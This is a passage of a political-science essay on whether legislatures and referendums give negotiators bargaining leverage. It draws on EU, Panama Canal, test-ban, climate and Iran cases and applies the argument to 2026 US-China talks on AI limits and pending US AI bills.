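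*Referendums in the EU's constitution building process* (Hug and Schulz, 2007) examined six issues on which the final text differed from the earlier draft. Countries with a referendum gained 1.11 points on average and those without one gained 0.94, a trivial difference. On the issues that experts considered vital to each government, the referendum countries did slightly worse than the others.

In theory, a referendum should help a government only if voters might reject the treaty. Hug and Schulz found that, among countries with referendums, those with more sceptical voters gained more on the six issues. The relationship was much weaker in countries without referendums, but the difference between the two groups was smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. If voters supported the treaty, announcing a referendum seemed to bring no benefit, and perhaps a small loss.

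The pattern also depended on how gains were measured. On vital issues, countries with more sceptical voters tended to gain more, whether or not they had called a referendum. Hug and Schulz also placed the draft and the final text on a map of positions and measured which governments the text had moved towards. By that measure, the text tended to move less towards governments with more sceptical voters, again whether or not they had called a referendum.

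A leader can also promise voters something without giving them a vote. Dorussen, Lenz and Ward (2007), in *Public commitment strategies in intergovernmental negotiations on the EU Constitutional Treaty*, studied which governments made such public commitments in the same talks, and what happened next:

| Voters at home | What happened |
|---|---|
| Negative about the treaty, many undecided | Governments were most likely to commit publicly, and the others generally gave way quickly |
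| Negative and decided | Commitments were less likely to change the text and made deadlock more likely |
| Relatively positive | Commitments were less likely to change the text |

Promises worked badly when voters liked the treaty, probably because other governments had little reason to fear a rejection. A concession may win over undecided voters, so other governments get something in return. If voters have firmly decided against a treaty, a concession is probably wasted on them, and the leader who made the promise can't easily back down.

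Governments chose when to go public, and they did so most often in the situation where it worked best. A simple success rate would therefore be misleading, because a leader with a different public could not expect the same success.

A study that scores the signed text counts better terms as gains, even though the treaty never took effect. French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. The Netherlands had announced its referendum during the talks, so the constraint that was supposed to strengthen its negotiators helped defeat the agreement.

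### Everyday lawmaking

Most EU decisions are ordinary laws, which ministers from the member states negotiate in the Council of Ministers. *Nash versus Schelling?*, a chapter by Bailer and Schneider (2006), begins with a dispute over chocolate. Belgium, France and the Netherlands opposed a plan to allow vegetable fats other than cocoa butter, and French chocolate makers demonstrated against it. Belgium and France delayed the plan for many years, but the EU eventually allowed six sorts of vegetable fat, provided they came from developing countries. The industry's pressure delayed the law and perhaps won the condition on where the fats came from, but it couldn't stop the law from passing.

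The chapter then tests whether models with domestic constraints predict the outcomes of EU laws better than Nash's formula alone. They didn't do much better. The most accurate constraint model combined a parliament's formal powers with its political distance from the government. Models based on whether a government had made threats, which measure citing a constraint rather than having one, did rather badly.

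Schneider and colleagues later ran a similar test on 66 proposed laws from 1999 and 2000, which raised 162 disputed issues. For each issue, they placed positions and outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a government as constrained if its parliament's committee on EU affairs had strong powers and disagreed with the cabinet. They gave constrained governments up to three times the normal weight.

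Nash's formula missed the actual outcome by an average of 21.0 points without constraints and 22.9 points with them. Guessing the middle position would have missed by 27.2 points. The formula came within 10 points of the outcome on 70 issues without constraints and on 63 with them. One reason that adding constraints did not improve the predictions is that several governments were constrained at once and their constraints tended to cancel out, much as in Tarar's model of two constrained negotiators.

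These committees are weak ratifiers, however. Some can give their minister binding instructions, but others can do little more than ask questions. In a parliamentary system, the government's parties usually hold a majority in parliament, so serious disagreement is uncommon. The study is therefore better evidence about parliamentary oversight than about legislatures that can reject a deal.

#### A veto or a vote

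Every state had to ratify the Amsterdam treaty, so a single refusal could have stopped it. Many ordinary EU laws need only a qualified majority, so a minister who truthfully says that her parliament won't let her concede may be outvoted. If the voting rule explains the difference, domestic constraints should matter more for laws that require unanimity.

The evidence on this is slight. On the 39 issues where ministers had to be unanimous and the European Parliament was only consulted, adding constraints reduced the average prediction error from 16.3 points to 16.1. On 12 other issues, where ministers had to be unanimous and the Parliament also had to agree, adding constraints made the predictions worse.

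In the EU, voting rules may matter less than the habit of seeking consensus. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006), in *Evidence with insight*, found that governments try to reach unanimous agreement even when a majority could outvote the rest. Alliances shift from one law to the next, so a government that helps another today can expect help later on something it cares about more. A minister with a serious problem at home will often get a concession without proving that her parliament would revolt. If she threatens too often, the others become less willing to help her.

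China and the United States don't have this kind of relationship. They meet less often, cooperate on fewer things, and can't be overruled by a majority vote. AI talks are closer to a treaty conference in this respect, because one government can block the result. But a treaty conference of fifteen friendly states is still very different from two rivals bargaining over limits on their most important technology.

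### When failure is expensive

The sceptics at Amsterdam were comfortable with the existing rules, which stayed in force if an issue dropped out of the treaty. Other governments negotiate when they badly need a deal.

During the eurozone crisis, several heavily indebted states needed help from their partners while financial markets were turning against them. Finke and Bailer, in *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union*, found that market pressure mattered a great deal at the height of the crisis and weakened the debtor countries. Some of those governments faced furious opposition at home, which Schelling's argument suggests should have helped them. But a creditor has little reason to improve its offer if it expects the debtor's parliament to accept almost anything to avoid financial collapse.

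Studies of International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans suggest that governments keep some bargaining leverage even when they need the money. Caraway, Rickard and Anner (2012), in *International Negotiations and Domestic Politics*, found that borrowers with stronger labour movements received less intrusive conditions on labour-market reform. Rickard and Caraway (2014), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of National Elections*, found that these conditions were also softer in loans negotiated shortly before a democratic election.

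These borrowers could point to the danger that strikes or defeat at the polls might wreck the programme, but they had no parliament that was certain to vote the loan down. The IMF wants its programmes to survive, and labour rules are only one part of a loan, so giving way on them may have been an easy way to protect the rest. The IMF may still have asked for more elsewhere, such as deeper spending cuts, in which case the borrower gained less than the labour conditions suggest. Governments also have some choice about when to ask for a loan, and those that approach the IMF just before an election may differ from those that wait.

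A government that expects to win an unrestricted AI race can let its legislature block a deal, because it thinks it would lose little. If it believes the race could end in disaster for everyone, its position is closer to that of the indebted states, and the other side will doubt that its legislature would really block a deal.

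## What case studies of past diplomacy show

Statistical studies compare what governments wanted with what they got. They rarely show what negotiators told each other about domestic constraints, but letters, minutes and memoirs sometimes do. In the best-documented American cases, foreign governments generally believed that the Senate or Congress could block a deal, and they sometimes changed the terms as a result. The changes were usually modest, and presidents spent at least as much effort getting around the constraint as using it as leverage.

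### Leaders prefer a free hand

Evans, Jacobson and Putnam's *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993) collected eleven studies of negotiations on subjects including nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade. The project built on Putnam's two-table argument, which gives leaders a reason to tie their own hands. Andrew Moravcsik, who wrote the volume's introduction, later argued in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State* (1994) that the case studies contradict the idea that leaders do this. According to him, leaders mostly guard their powers and try to loosen the constraints they face, which he calls "cutting slack".

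His explanation is that leaders care more about their position at home than the bargaining models assume. Foreign negotiations give them several advantages over their domestic opponents. They set the agenda, know more about the talks, and can present parliament with a finished deal that is hard to reopen. A leader who asks the legislature to set strict terms gives up some of these advantages and may struggle to regain them after the talks.

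At the 1978 Bonn summit, leaders used foreign pressure to overcome domestic opposition, a tactic known as "cutting slack." Chancellor Schmidt was one of several who welcomed this pressure. According to Putnam, Japanese politicians and officials who wanted more economic stimulus used American demands as an argument against their own finance ministry. American negotiators sometimes invited foreign governments to press them harder to cut oil imports, because they favored a tougher energy policy than they could get at home. Schelling's negotiator does the reverse, using domestic opposition to win concessions from foreigners.

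Some leaders refused to tie their hands even when a close colleague advised it. Nigel Lawson, later Margaret Thatcher's finance minister, wanted Britain to join the European Monetary System, which limited movements in exchange rates. He argued that membership would impose financial discipline, and that the colleagues most likely to resist that discipline were also the keenest to join. Thatcher repeatedly refused because she thought membership would reduce her freedom of maneuver. The commitment would have been aimed at opponents in Britain, but her objection also applies to commitments aimed at a foreign negotiator.

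Moravcsik expects leaders to cut slack when they care more about getting an agreement than about how countries divide the gains. When they care more about the division, tying their hands should look more attractive. His evidence comes from European integration, where governments badly wanted many of the agreements, so it may understate how often leaders tie their hands in more hostile talks. In *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000) do credit constraining institutions for many of Europe's successes against the United States.

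The finding also applies only to constraints that leaders create on purpose. A president who would never provoke the Senate may still get better terms because the Senate exists.

#### Constituents who want a deal

The people at home may also want an agreement more than their negotiator does. In *Beyond two-level games*, Knopf (1993) reexamined the subject of one of the eleven studies, the American and Soviet talks on medium-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s, and argued that Putnam's two tables left out the allies. The United States planned to station new missiles in Western Europe, where large protest movements opposed them. Of the 23 American officials Knopf interviewed about arms control, 17 brought up these missiles or European pressure without being asked. In his account, this pressure led Washington to propose the "zero option", under which neither side would have any such missiles.

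American officials suspected that Moscow was encouraging the protests in the hope of stopping the missiles without giving anything in return. This is the reverse of Schelling's argument, since the other side has a reason to wait if it expects a negotiator's own supporters to make her concede.

### Panama: better terms after the signing

The Panama Canal talks of the 1970s offer some of the best support for the conjecture. The American secretary of state warned that a treaty would need the votes of sixty-seven senators, and the warnings were easy to believe. In 1975 more than a third of the Senate, enough to defeat a treaty, had sponsored a resolution against giving up American control of the Canal Zone, the strip of Panama that the United States governed. Jimmy Carter's negotiators could not have staged this opposition, because the resolution came two years before the final talks, under a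 different president.

Panama's leader, General Omar Torrijos, behaved as though he believed the U.S. Senate might reject the Panama Canal treaties. He received dozens of visiting senators and tried to win them over. When Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, told him in early 1978 that the treaties would not pass without changes, Torrijos agreed to accept some.

Money had been a major dispute before the signing. Panama asked for about $1 billion up front and several hundred million dollars a year. Congress was very unlikely to approve such sums, and the final agreement paid Panama out of the canal's tolls instead. But Carter might have refused to pay a billion dollars even without opposition in Congress, so it is hard to say how much Congress affected the outcome.

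The events after the two leaders signed the treaties in September 1977 are more informative. Senators complained that the text didn't clearly allow the United States to defend the canal once Panama owned it, or let American warships go to the front of the line in an emergency. Carter and Torrijos issued a joint statement saying it did both, and the Senate then wrote this statement into the treaty. Dennis DeConcini, a first-term senator from Arizona, held out for a further condition allowing the United States to use force inside Panama to reopen the canal. The Senate added it and approved the treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than it needed.

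Panama signed the canal treaties with the United States, then accepted different terms a few months later, after the Senate intervened. The two sets of terms are useful to compare because the governments and the canal were the same. The later terms were better for the United States, at least in the senators' view, and the obvious reason Torrijos accepted them is that he feared the Senate would otherwise reject the treaties.

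The hawkish senators got better terms, but Carter gained less than they did. He had not wanted DeConcini's condition, which outraged Panamanians and nearly destroyed the agreement, and he then had to rescue the deal. To calm the Panamanians, the Senate attached a statement to the second treaty denying that the United States had any right to interfere in Panama's internal affairs. The Senate left the main American concession unchanged, and Panama would still take over the canal at the end of 1999.

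Putnam's assumption that ratifiers cannot amend a deal failed for the Panama Canal treaties, because Torrijos preferred a slightly worse treaty to starting again. A legislature may be able to ask for a little more when the other side has already told its public that it has won, as Torrijos had in a national vote in October 1977.

### The test ban: how many inspections?

In the talks on banning nuclear tests, the American and Soviet leaders both said people at home limited what they could accept. The main obstacle was underground testing. Instruments of the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government regarded these inspections as a cover for spying. It had offered three a year in 1960 but later withdrew the offer and insisted it would accept none.

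On December 19, 1962, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he was willing to allow two or three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban. He explained that Kennedy and his representatives had said the Senate would not ratify a ban without a minimum number of inspections, and that he was ready to meet Kennedy halfway if this was the only difficulty.

Leaders rarely explain a concession this way in writing. An American cited the constraint, Khrushchev accepted it as real, at least in the letter, and the Soviet position moved from none to three. Up to this point, the case looks like a clear success for the conjecture.

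However, the Soviet Union had already offered three in 1960, so Khrushchev was returning to an old position. He may also have wanted an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis that October and used the Senate as a convenient reason for a step he already favored. A leader looks more generous when he presents a concession as help with the other side's legislature than when he admits he has changed his mind.

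The Americans had been asking for eight to ten inspections and came down to seven in early 1963. Khrushchev would not go above three. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet official that a few inspections would be enough, but Dean denied this. In April, Khrushchev complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor who carried messages between him and Kennedy, that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections by telling them this would secure a treaty. He said the Americans had then asked for more and made him look foolish, so he could not go back to his ministers again.

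Khrushchev knew from the Senate's two-thirds rule that some inspections were necessary, but not how many. Like the laboratory responders who knew that an agent had a maximum but not what it was, he had to guess, and he guessed too low.

Khrushchev's own constraint was harder to check. Kennedy took it seriously enough to tell Cousins that he and Khrushchev had similar problems with hardliners at home, but Kennedy did not accept three inspections. His hardliners included military leaders who wanted to keep testing, and he doubted that the Senate would pass a complete test ban even with seven inspections.

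The United States and the Soviet Union could have compromised on five inspections. But they also disagreed about how inspections would work, such as how large an area each would cover, so agreeing on a number might not have been enough. In the summer of 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where neither side needed inspectors, and left out underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

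Together, the two sides' domestic constraints produced a smaller deal that both sets of ratifiers could accept, but neither side's constraint won it a better share of the original deal. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries kept testing underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. Negotiators on AI limits could reach a similar result if each side's hardliners object to inspections. They would probably agree to limit the activities that each country can already observe from outside, and leave out training and testing inside data centers, which may be what most needs limiting.

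### What senators ask in return

Kennedy won some of those 80 votes by making concessions at home. The military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States would keep testing underground, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve its ability to detect foreign explosions. Kennedy accepted these conditions, and the Soviet Union conceded nothing to meet them.

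In *The Ratification Premium*, Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz (2018) argue that a dovish president has to concede more than a hawkish one to get an arms control treaty through the Senate. Suppose senators are unsure whether a treaty is safe. If a president with a hawkish reputation supports it, they can infer that it probably is, because he would have opposed a dangerous one. A dovish president might support almost any treaty, so senators learn much less from his support. He therefore has to offer them something extra (the premium in the title), typically a tougher defense policy in other areas.

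President Obama's New START treaty with Russia fits this pattern. To win Republican votes in 2010, his administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, and the Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26. Ronald Reagan's treaty on medium-range missiles had passed 93 to 5. But the two treaties dealt with different weapons, and the parties were further apart by 2010, so the gap between the votes doesn't measure the premium.

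The premium complicates Schelling's argument. A dovish president who says the Senate will refuse a treaty is easy to believe, since everyone can see that senators distrust him. But the other side can also see that he has money and policies to offer for their votes, and it can reasonably tell him to win the senators over himself. If he wants the treaty badly, he will, and the constraint then burdens his own taxpayers more than it burdens the foreign government.

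A hawkish president can get the same treaty through the Senate more easily than a dovish one, so his warnings about the Senate are less credible. He may not need them, because he is likely to bargain hard anyway. A foreign government's best partner may therefore be a hawk who wants an agreement for his own reasons.

### Climate: ignoring the Senate, then avoiding it

In July 1997, before the Kyoto climate conference, the US Senate set out its terms for an agreement in a resolution sponsored by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, which passed 95 to 0. The resolution said that the United States should not sign any agreement that required rich countries to cut emissions unless it also set new commitments for developing countries over the same period. It also said that the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

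The Senate had said publicly, and with support from both parties, what it wanted, which gave negotiators about as clear a constraint as they could hope for. Yet the conference set no new limits for developing countries.

One reason is that the European governments pressing for deep cuts in American emissions could not give the Senate what it asked for. The concession had to come from countries such as China and India, which refused new obligations, and the United States had agreed in 1995 that the next round of talks would not impose any on them. Because the Senate's demand lay outside those countries' win-sets, more pressure was likely to bring failure rather than better terms.

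The administration also weakened the signal. President Clinton's opening position was to return emissions to their 1990 level. In Kyoto, Vice President Al Gore said the American delegation would show more flexibility, and the delegation then agreed to a cut of 7 percent below 1990, although new accounting rules made part of this easier to achieve. Other governments had little reason to treat the Senate's position as fixed while American negotiators were making concessions.

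The United States did get some of what it wanted, including the right to meet part of its target by buying emission permits from other countries, which many Europeans disliked. This could be a gain from the constraint, or it could equally reflect the fact that an emissions treaty was worth much less without the world's largest emitter at the time.

Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Putnam would call this involuntary defection, though that label is generous to the Americans, who, like the other parties, knew the Senate's terms before the United States signed.

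Governments at the 2015 Paris climate talks planned from the start for an agreement that wouldn't need the US Senate's consent. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who chaired the conference, said publicly that summer that Congress would reject any agreement it had to vote on, and that negotiators needed a form that didn't require a vote. Each country therefore set its own target, and the agreement didn't make the targets legally binding. On the last day, the Americans found the word "shall" in the provision on developed countries' economy-wide emissions cuts. They insisted on "should", because a binding duty would probably have required the Senate's consent. The organizers called the original word a mistake and changed it.

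The answer to all three questions is yes for that one word, because the Americans cited the Senate, the others believed them, and the text changed. The effect on the agreement as a whole is less certain. The European Union wanted binding targets but China and India did not, so the targets might have been voluntary even if the Senate had supported binding ones. The weaker form also benefited President Obama, who could join without a Senate vote.

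The weaker form also made leaving easy. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement, President Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again, all without a Senate vote. The other governments had believed in the constraint and accommodated it, but the next president could reverse the American commitment they got.

### Iran: can the president deliver?

In the talks on Iran's nuclear program, Congress gave American negotiators a reason to demand more, but it also made their promises harder to believe. Iran was to limit its program in exchange for relief from economic sanctions, many of which Congress had written into law. NIAC, an Iranian-American group that favored diplomacy, pointed out that the president could usually suspend these sanctions only for limited periods. It argued that threats of new sanctions in Congress damaged the negotiators' credibility by strengthening Iranian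 hardliners' claim that no concession would ever bring relief.

The general theory in *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) is that a government that threatens another must also convince it that the punishment will stop if it complies. Otherwise the target expects to suffer whatever it does and may as well resist. Domestic hardliners make the threat more believable, but they also make it harder for the target to believe that complying will end the punishment. Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, lists two-level games among the ideas whose downsides his cases expose.

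The Iranian and Libyan cases both count against the tactic of showing the other side an angry hardliner. Pauly attributes Iran's acceptance of nuclear limits in 2015 to several changes, including a law that set bounds on Congress's role in sanctions relief, rather than to fear of Congress. Similarly, when Libya agreed to give up its weapons programs in 2003, the United States and Britain had kept officials who might wreck the deal out of the talks.

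#### A limited form of review

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement*, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 gives Congress 30 days to review an agreement, during which the president may not relax the sanctions that Congress has passed. Congress can pass a resolution of disapproval, but if it does nothing, the president may waive sanctions as far as the law permits.

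Under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015, Obama could veto a resolution of disapproval, and opponents would then need two thirds of both houses to override him. Thirty-four senators, enough to defeat a treaty, could therefore save the agreement. The resolution never reached his desk, because only 58 senators voted to end debate on it, two short of the 60 needed.

The law did cause delay. The review period doubled to 60 days if the agreement arrived during the summer, and this one did. The Washington Institute warned that a long wait would give opponents in both countries a chance to organize, and could tempt negotiators to lock in the accord before Congress had reviewed it. The UN Security Council endorsed the agreement six days after it was concluded, when Congress was just starting its review.

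#### Did Congress improve the terms?

The Nation's *Behind the Scenes* reports that the administration hardened its position and slowed progress in the final stage of the talks with Iran, mainly for domestic political reasons. So Congress probably affected what American negotiators asked for. It is harder to establish whether Iran gave more as a result, because Iran had constraints too. Days before the last round, its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, gave a speech containing demands that the Washington Post reported could limit what Iranian negotiators were able to concede. Each side could point to someone at home who would object to concessions, much as in the models where two constraints offset each other.

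Iranians had reason to believe that Congress was hostile. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel an agreement that Congress had not approved. The letter made it more credible that Obama couldn't concede much, but it also gave Iran reason to think his promises might not last, and a government will concede less in return for a promise it expects to expire.

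The warning proved correct. The agreement was a political commitment, not a treaty, and President Trump abandoned it in 2018 without needing anyone's consent. Jonas and Davidson (2022) explain that American presidents can make some agreements alone and others with the approval of Congress, without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires.

The review act is still in force. In June 2026 Trump announced a memorandum of understanding with Iran and said, "Send it to Congress, please". JINSA, a hawkish Washington think tank, wanted Congress to check the deal. Its *Congress Must Review Iran MOU* (2026) welcomed Trump's statement and noted that the law gave him five days to submit the text. A writer at Just Security wanted Congress to repeal the law, or at least allow sanctions relief during the review, arguing that diplomacy requires flexibility. Neither treated the law mainly as a way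 to get more out of Iran.

### Reiter's case for flexibility

The political scientist Dan Reiter makes a broader argument against Schelling in *Untied Hands* (2025). He claims that states don't tie their hands to make threats believable, even in the Cold War episodes that made the idea famous. In the opening chapter, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025), he argues that a government that cannot back down may have to fight "the wrong war", one it would rather have avoided. Such a war would be so damaging, above all between nuclear powers, that leaders prefer to keep their options open even if others doubt their threats a little.

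The argument that governments avoid tying their own hands is strongest where doing so should have been most useful. The United States needed to persuade Moscow that it would risk its own cities for distant allies, which was in doubt, and a treaty requiring it to fight would have helped. Yet Reiter finds that every alliance treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed contained language that let them stay out of a war without violating the treaty. Schelling saw small American garrisons abroad, such as the one in Berlin, as tripwires because the soldiers' deaths would force Washington to respond, but Reiter argues that governments did not send them for that purpose. He treats Vietnam as an exception because alliance commitments helped pull the United States into that war.

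In a short notice of Reiter's book, the political scientist Gleditsch summarizes its historical finding as essentially no cases in which brinkmanship led to successful coercion. If leaders with so much to gain from binding themselves declined to do it, trade and climate negotiators may not do it often either. Reiter's conclusion also agrees with Moravcsik's findings in a different field.

But binding oneself is less dangerous in treaty bargaining than in a threat of war. If the tactic fails, a leader who has committed herself to fight must go to war, while a negotiator who cannot concede goes home without an agreement. That may be harmful, but it is seldom a catastrophe, and the talks can usually resume. Leaders therefore have less reason to fear binding themselves in treaty bargaining, and evidence about war cannot show that they avoid doing so in treaty talks.

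Reiter's evidence also concerns constraints that leaders choose. Presidents did not create the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties and cannot suspend it. Reiter doesn't say whether such a preexisting constraint improves the terms of a treaty.

The North Atlantic Treaty suggests that a domestic constraint can give a government bargaining leverage. In 1949 the European governments wanted the treaty to commit the United States firmly to their defense, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson told them that senators would not accept an automatic obligation to go to war. The final text lets each member take the action "it deems necessary" if another is attacked. The Senate's objection helped win the flexibility that Reiter describes, although Acheson and President Truman may well have wanted it too.

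In negotiations over AI limits, the value of flexibility depends on how bad the no-deal outcome is. If failed talks mean another year of export controls, a leader can tolerate being unable to concede. If she thinks they mean an uncontrolled race towards systems that neither country can manage, she is closer to the position of Reiter's Cold War leaders and has good reason to keep the power to concede.

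### What negotiators reveal

All these histories depend on what the participants chose to say and write down. A negotiator has reason to exaggerate her constraints during the talks, and she may misreport them later too. She can blame the legislature if the deal is criticized as weak, or may prefer to credit her own skill if it is praised. Her foreign counterpart would rather tell his public that he made allowances for a difficult Senate than that the Americans outbargained him.

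The public record can therefore be the opposite of the truth. According to Putnam, only Schmidt's closest advisers doubted his show of reluctance at Bonn, so a historian with only newspapers and official statements would have believed it. Private records are better, but they can conflict, as they did over what Dean said about the number of inspections.

Even perfect records couldn't show how the Panama treaties would have turned out with a friendlier Senate, or the 2015 Iran agreement if Congress had had no say. Scholars of the Iran talks disagree even about the effect of sanctions, a much larger influence than Congress. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 10-7*, a debate among historians and political scientists, the writer Trita Parsi argues that sanctions had little effect on Iran's bargaining position and that the West could have had better terms before imposing them. Others give sanctions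 much of the credit. Experts who can't agree on whether years of sanctions improved the deal are unlikely to agree on what a few hostile speeches in the Senate added.

Comparisons are more convincing when a text changes between signing and ratification, as in Panama, because this leaves less room for other explanations. Secret instructions are also valuable, because they show the least a government would accept before it heard about the other side's constraint. If it then accepted less, and its internal papers give the constraint as the reason, the case for the conjecture is fairly strong. Governments usually keep such papers closed for decades, so outsiders studying current AI talks will have to rely mostly on drafts, leaks and changes in public positions.

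## The United States: constraints its negotiators can cite on AI

American negotiators could point to strong opposition at home if China asked for more advanced chips. They would find it harder to say that Congress or the AI companies prevent them from accepting limits on AI, because many of those lawmakers and companies are asking for limits. President Trump has also publicly presented his objections to AI regulation as his own policy.

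### The talks in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that at the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to set up a Board of Trade to work on tariffs. The agreements from that meeting and the next, in Washington in September, also included better communication about AI risks.

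Shortly before Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with Trump's public statements. That week Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On September 24, hours before he met Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

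The summit still produced an agreement. Late on September 25, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next session due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for AI.) It was unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments issued separate statements, and the extracts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the Chinese one says "AI" where the American one says "SI". They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

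On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chips. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen three days later, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Trump also told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least minimum guardrails, though they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

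The next day Bessent was more specific. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved when the military uses AI to make decisions, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Trump and Xi plan to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They remain divided over chips and still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which runs to January 10, 2027.

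### Whose refusal is it?

Schelling's negotiator says she would accept a deal but her senate would not. In the public remarks quoted here, neither Trump nor Bessent mentions anyone whose consent Trump would need. Trump said he wanted to leave AI where it was and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice, which is part of his own administration. Bessent explained the ceiling on chip sales to China by saying Trump had taken a "very firm line". Officials may have said something else in private.

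In Shenzhen, Trump did mention one domestic group when he said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, thought a farm deal could help Trump politically after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections, especially in agricultural states. But Trump was asking for a favor. His weakness at home gives him a reason to make a deal, and China can offer him help for farmers.

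A president who sincerely prefers no limits on AI can refuse them credibly without a hostile Senate, because his leverage comes from being content with no deal. A domestic constraint becomes useful when the other side can see that he wants an agreement and might concede more to get it.

Trump may be moving into that position. In September he wanted to leave AI alone, but in November he spoke of minimum guardrails. Chinese officials have reason to think his views could change again. If he comes to want a modest agreement and they ask for a larger one, he will need a reason to go no further, and he may look to Congress for one.

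### Senators who ask for a deal

On September 23, the day before Trump met Xi at the White House, seventeen senators asked him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on guardrails and global standards for advanced AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they wanted the talks to cover standards for development and testing, monitoring of models, human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms".

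These senators are pressing Trump to make a deal, so he can't use them as a reason to refuse one. If he told Xi that the Senate would never accept AI limits, Xi could quote their letter. China might also hold back concessions and wait for the senators to wear Trump down, as American officials suspected Moscow of doing with the European peace movement in the 1980s.

The letter could support the narrower claim that Trump can accept limits only with inspection. China has some reason to believe this, because the letter is public and Trump is unlikely to have arranged it. Maria Cantwell, the senator who announced it, is a leading Democrat and was working on AI safety bills in 2024, long before these talks.

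But the senators listed verification among the subjects the conversations should include, and didn't threaten to reject an agreement without it. Even if all seventeen had made that threat, they would be only half of the thirty-four senators needed to defeat a treaty. A negotiator who wanted to use this constraint would need more senators and a clearer threat.

She would also need to know what would satisfy the senators. "Technological verification" could mean foreign inspectors inside a data center, or sensors and records that engineers check from a distance. If the senators would accept either, China can offer whichever reveals less, and the constraint gets the American negotiator only the weaker form of verification.

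Inspections would presumably apply to both countries, and American security agencies might not want Chinese inspectors near data centers that also do military work. The same negotiator could then cite the Senate to demand inspections in China and the agencies to refuse them in the United States, and China could reasonably ask which constraint was real.

### Bills to regulate AI at home

Members of Congress have also proposed limits that don't depend on China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The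 SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow.

None of these bills is law, and a foreign government would struggle to predict whether any will pass. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act began in July with a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), but he has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

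There is clearer evidence of the political pressure behind the bills. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Democrats will control Congress from January. Hashim and colleagues also report a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown, and cite a Republican congressman who advised his party to address voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

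A domestic law of this kind could weaken American negotiators. Suppose that limits on American developers are worth 40 points to China, and that matching limits on its own developers would cost it 30. China would accept a deal that exchanged one for the other. If Congress has already imposed the American limits, China has its 40 points and no reason to pay the 30. Congress could reduce the problem by letting officials relax some limits if China doesn't match them, though this would only work if China believed that they might really do it. (If the limits are worth having whatever China does, losing this leverage is no reason to vote against them.)

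The SAFE AI Act could also help by giving the government, in advance, the power to carry out an agreement. If Trump promised China that American companies would not increase their models' capabilities beyond a certain rate, he might need Congress to make the promise enforceable. With the law already in place, Chinese negotiators would not have to wonder whether Congress would follow through after they signed.

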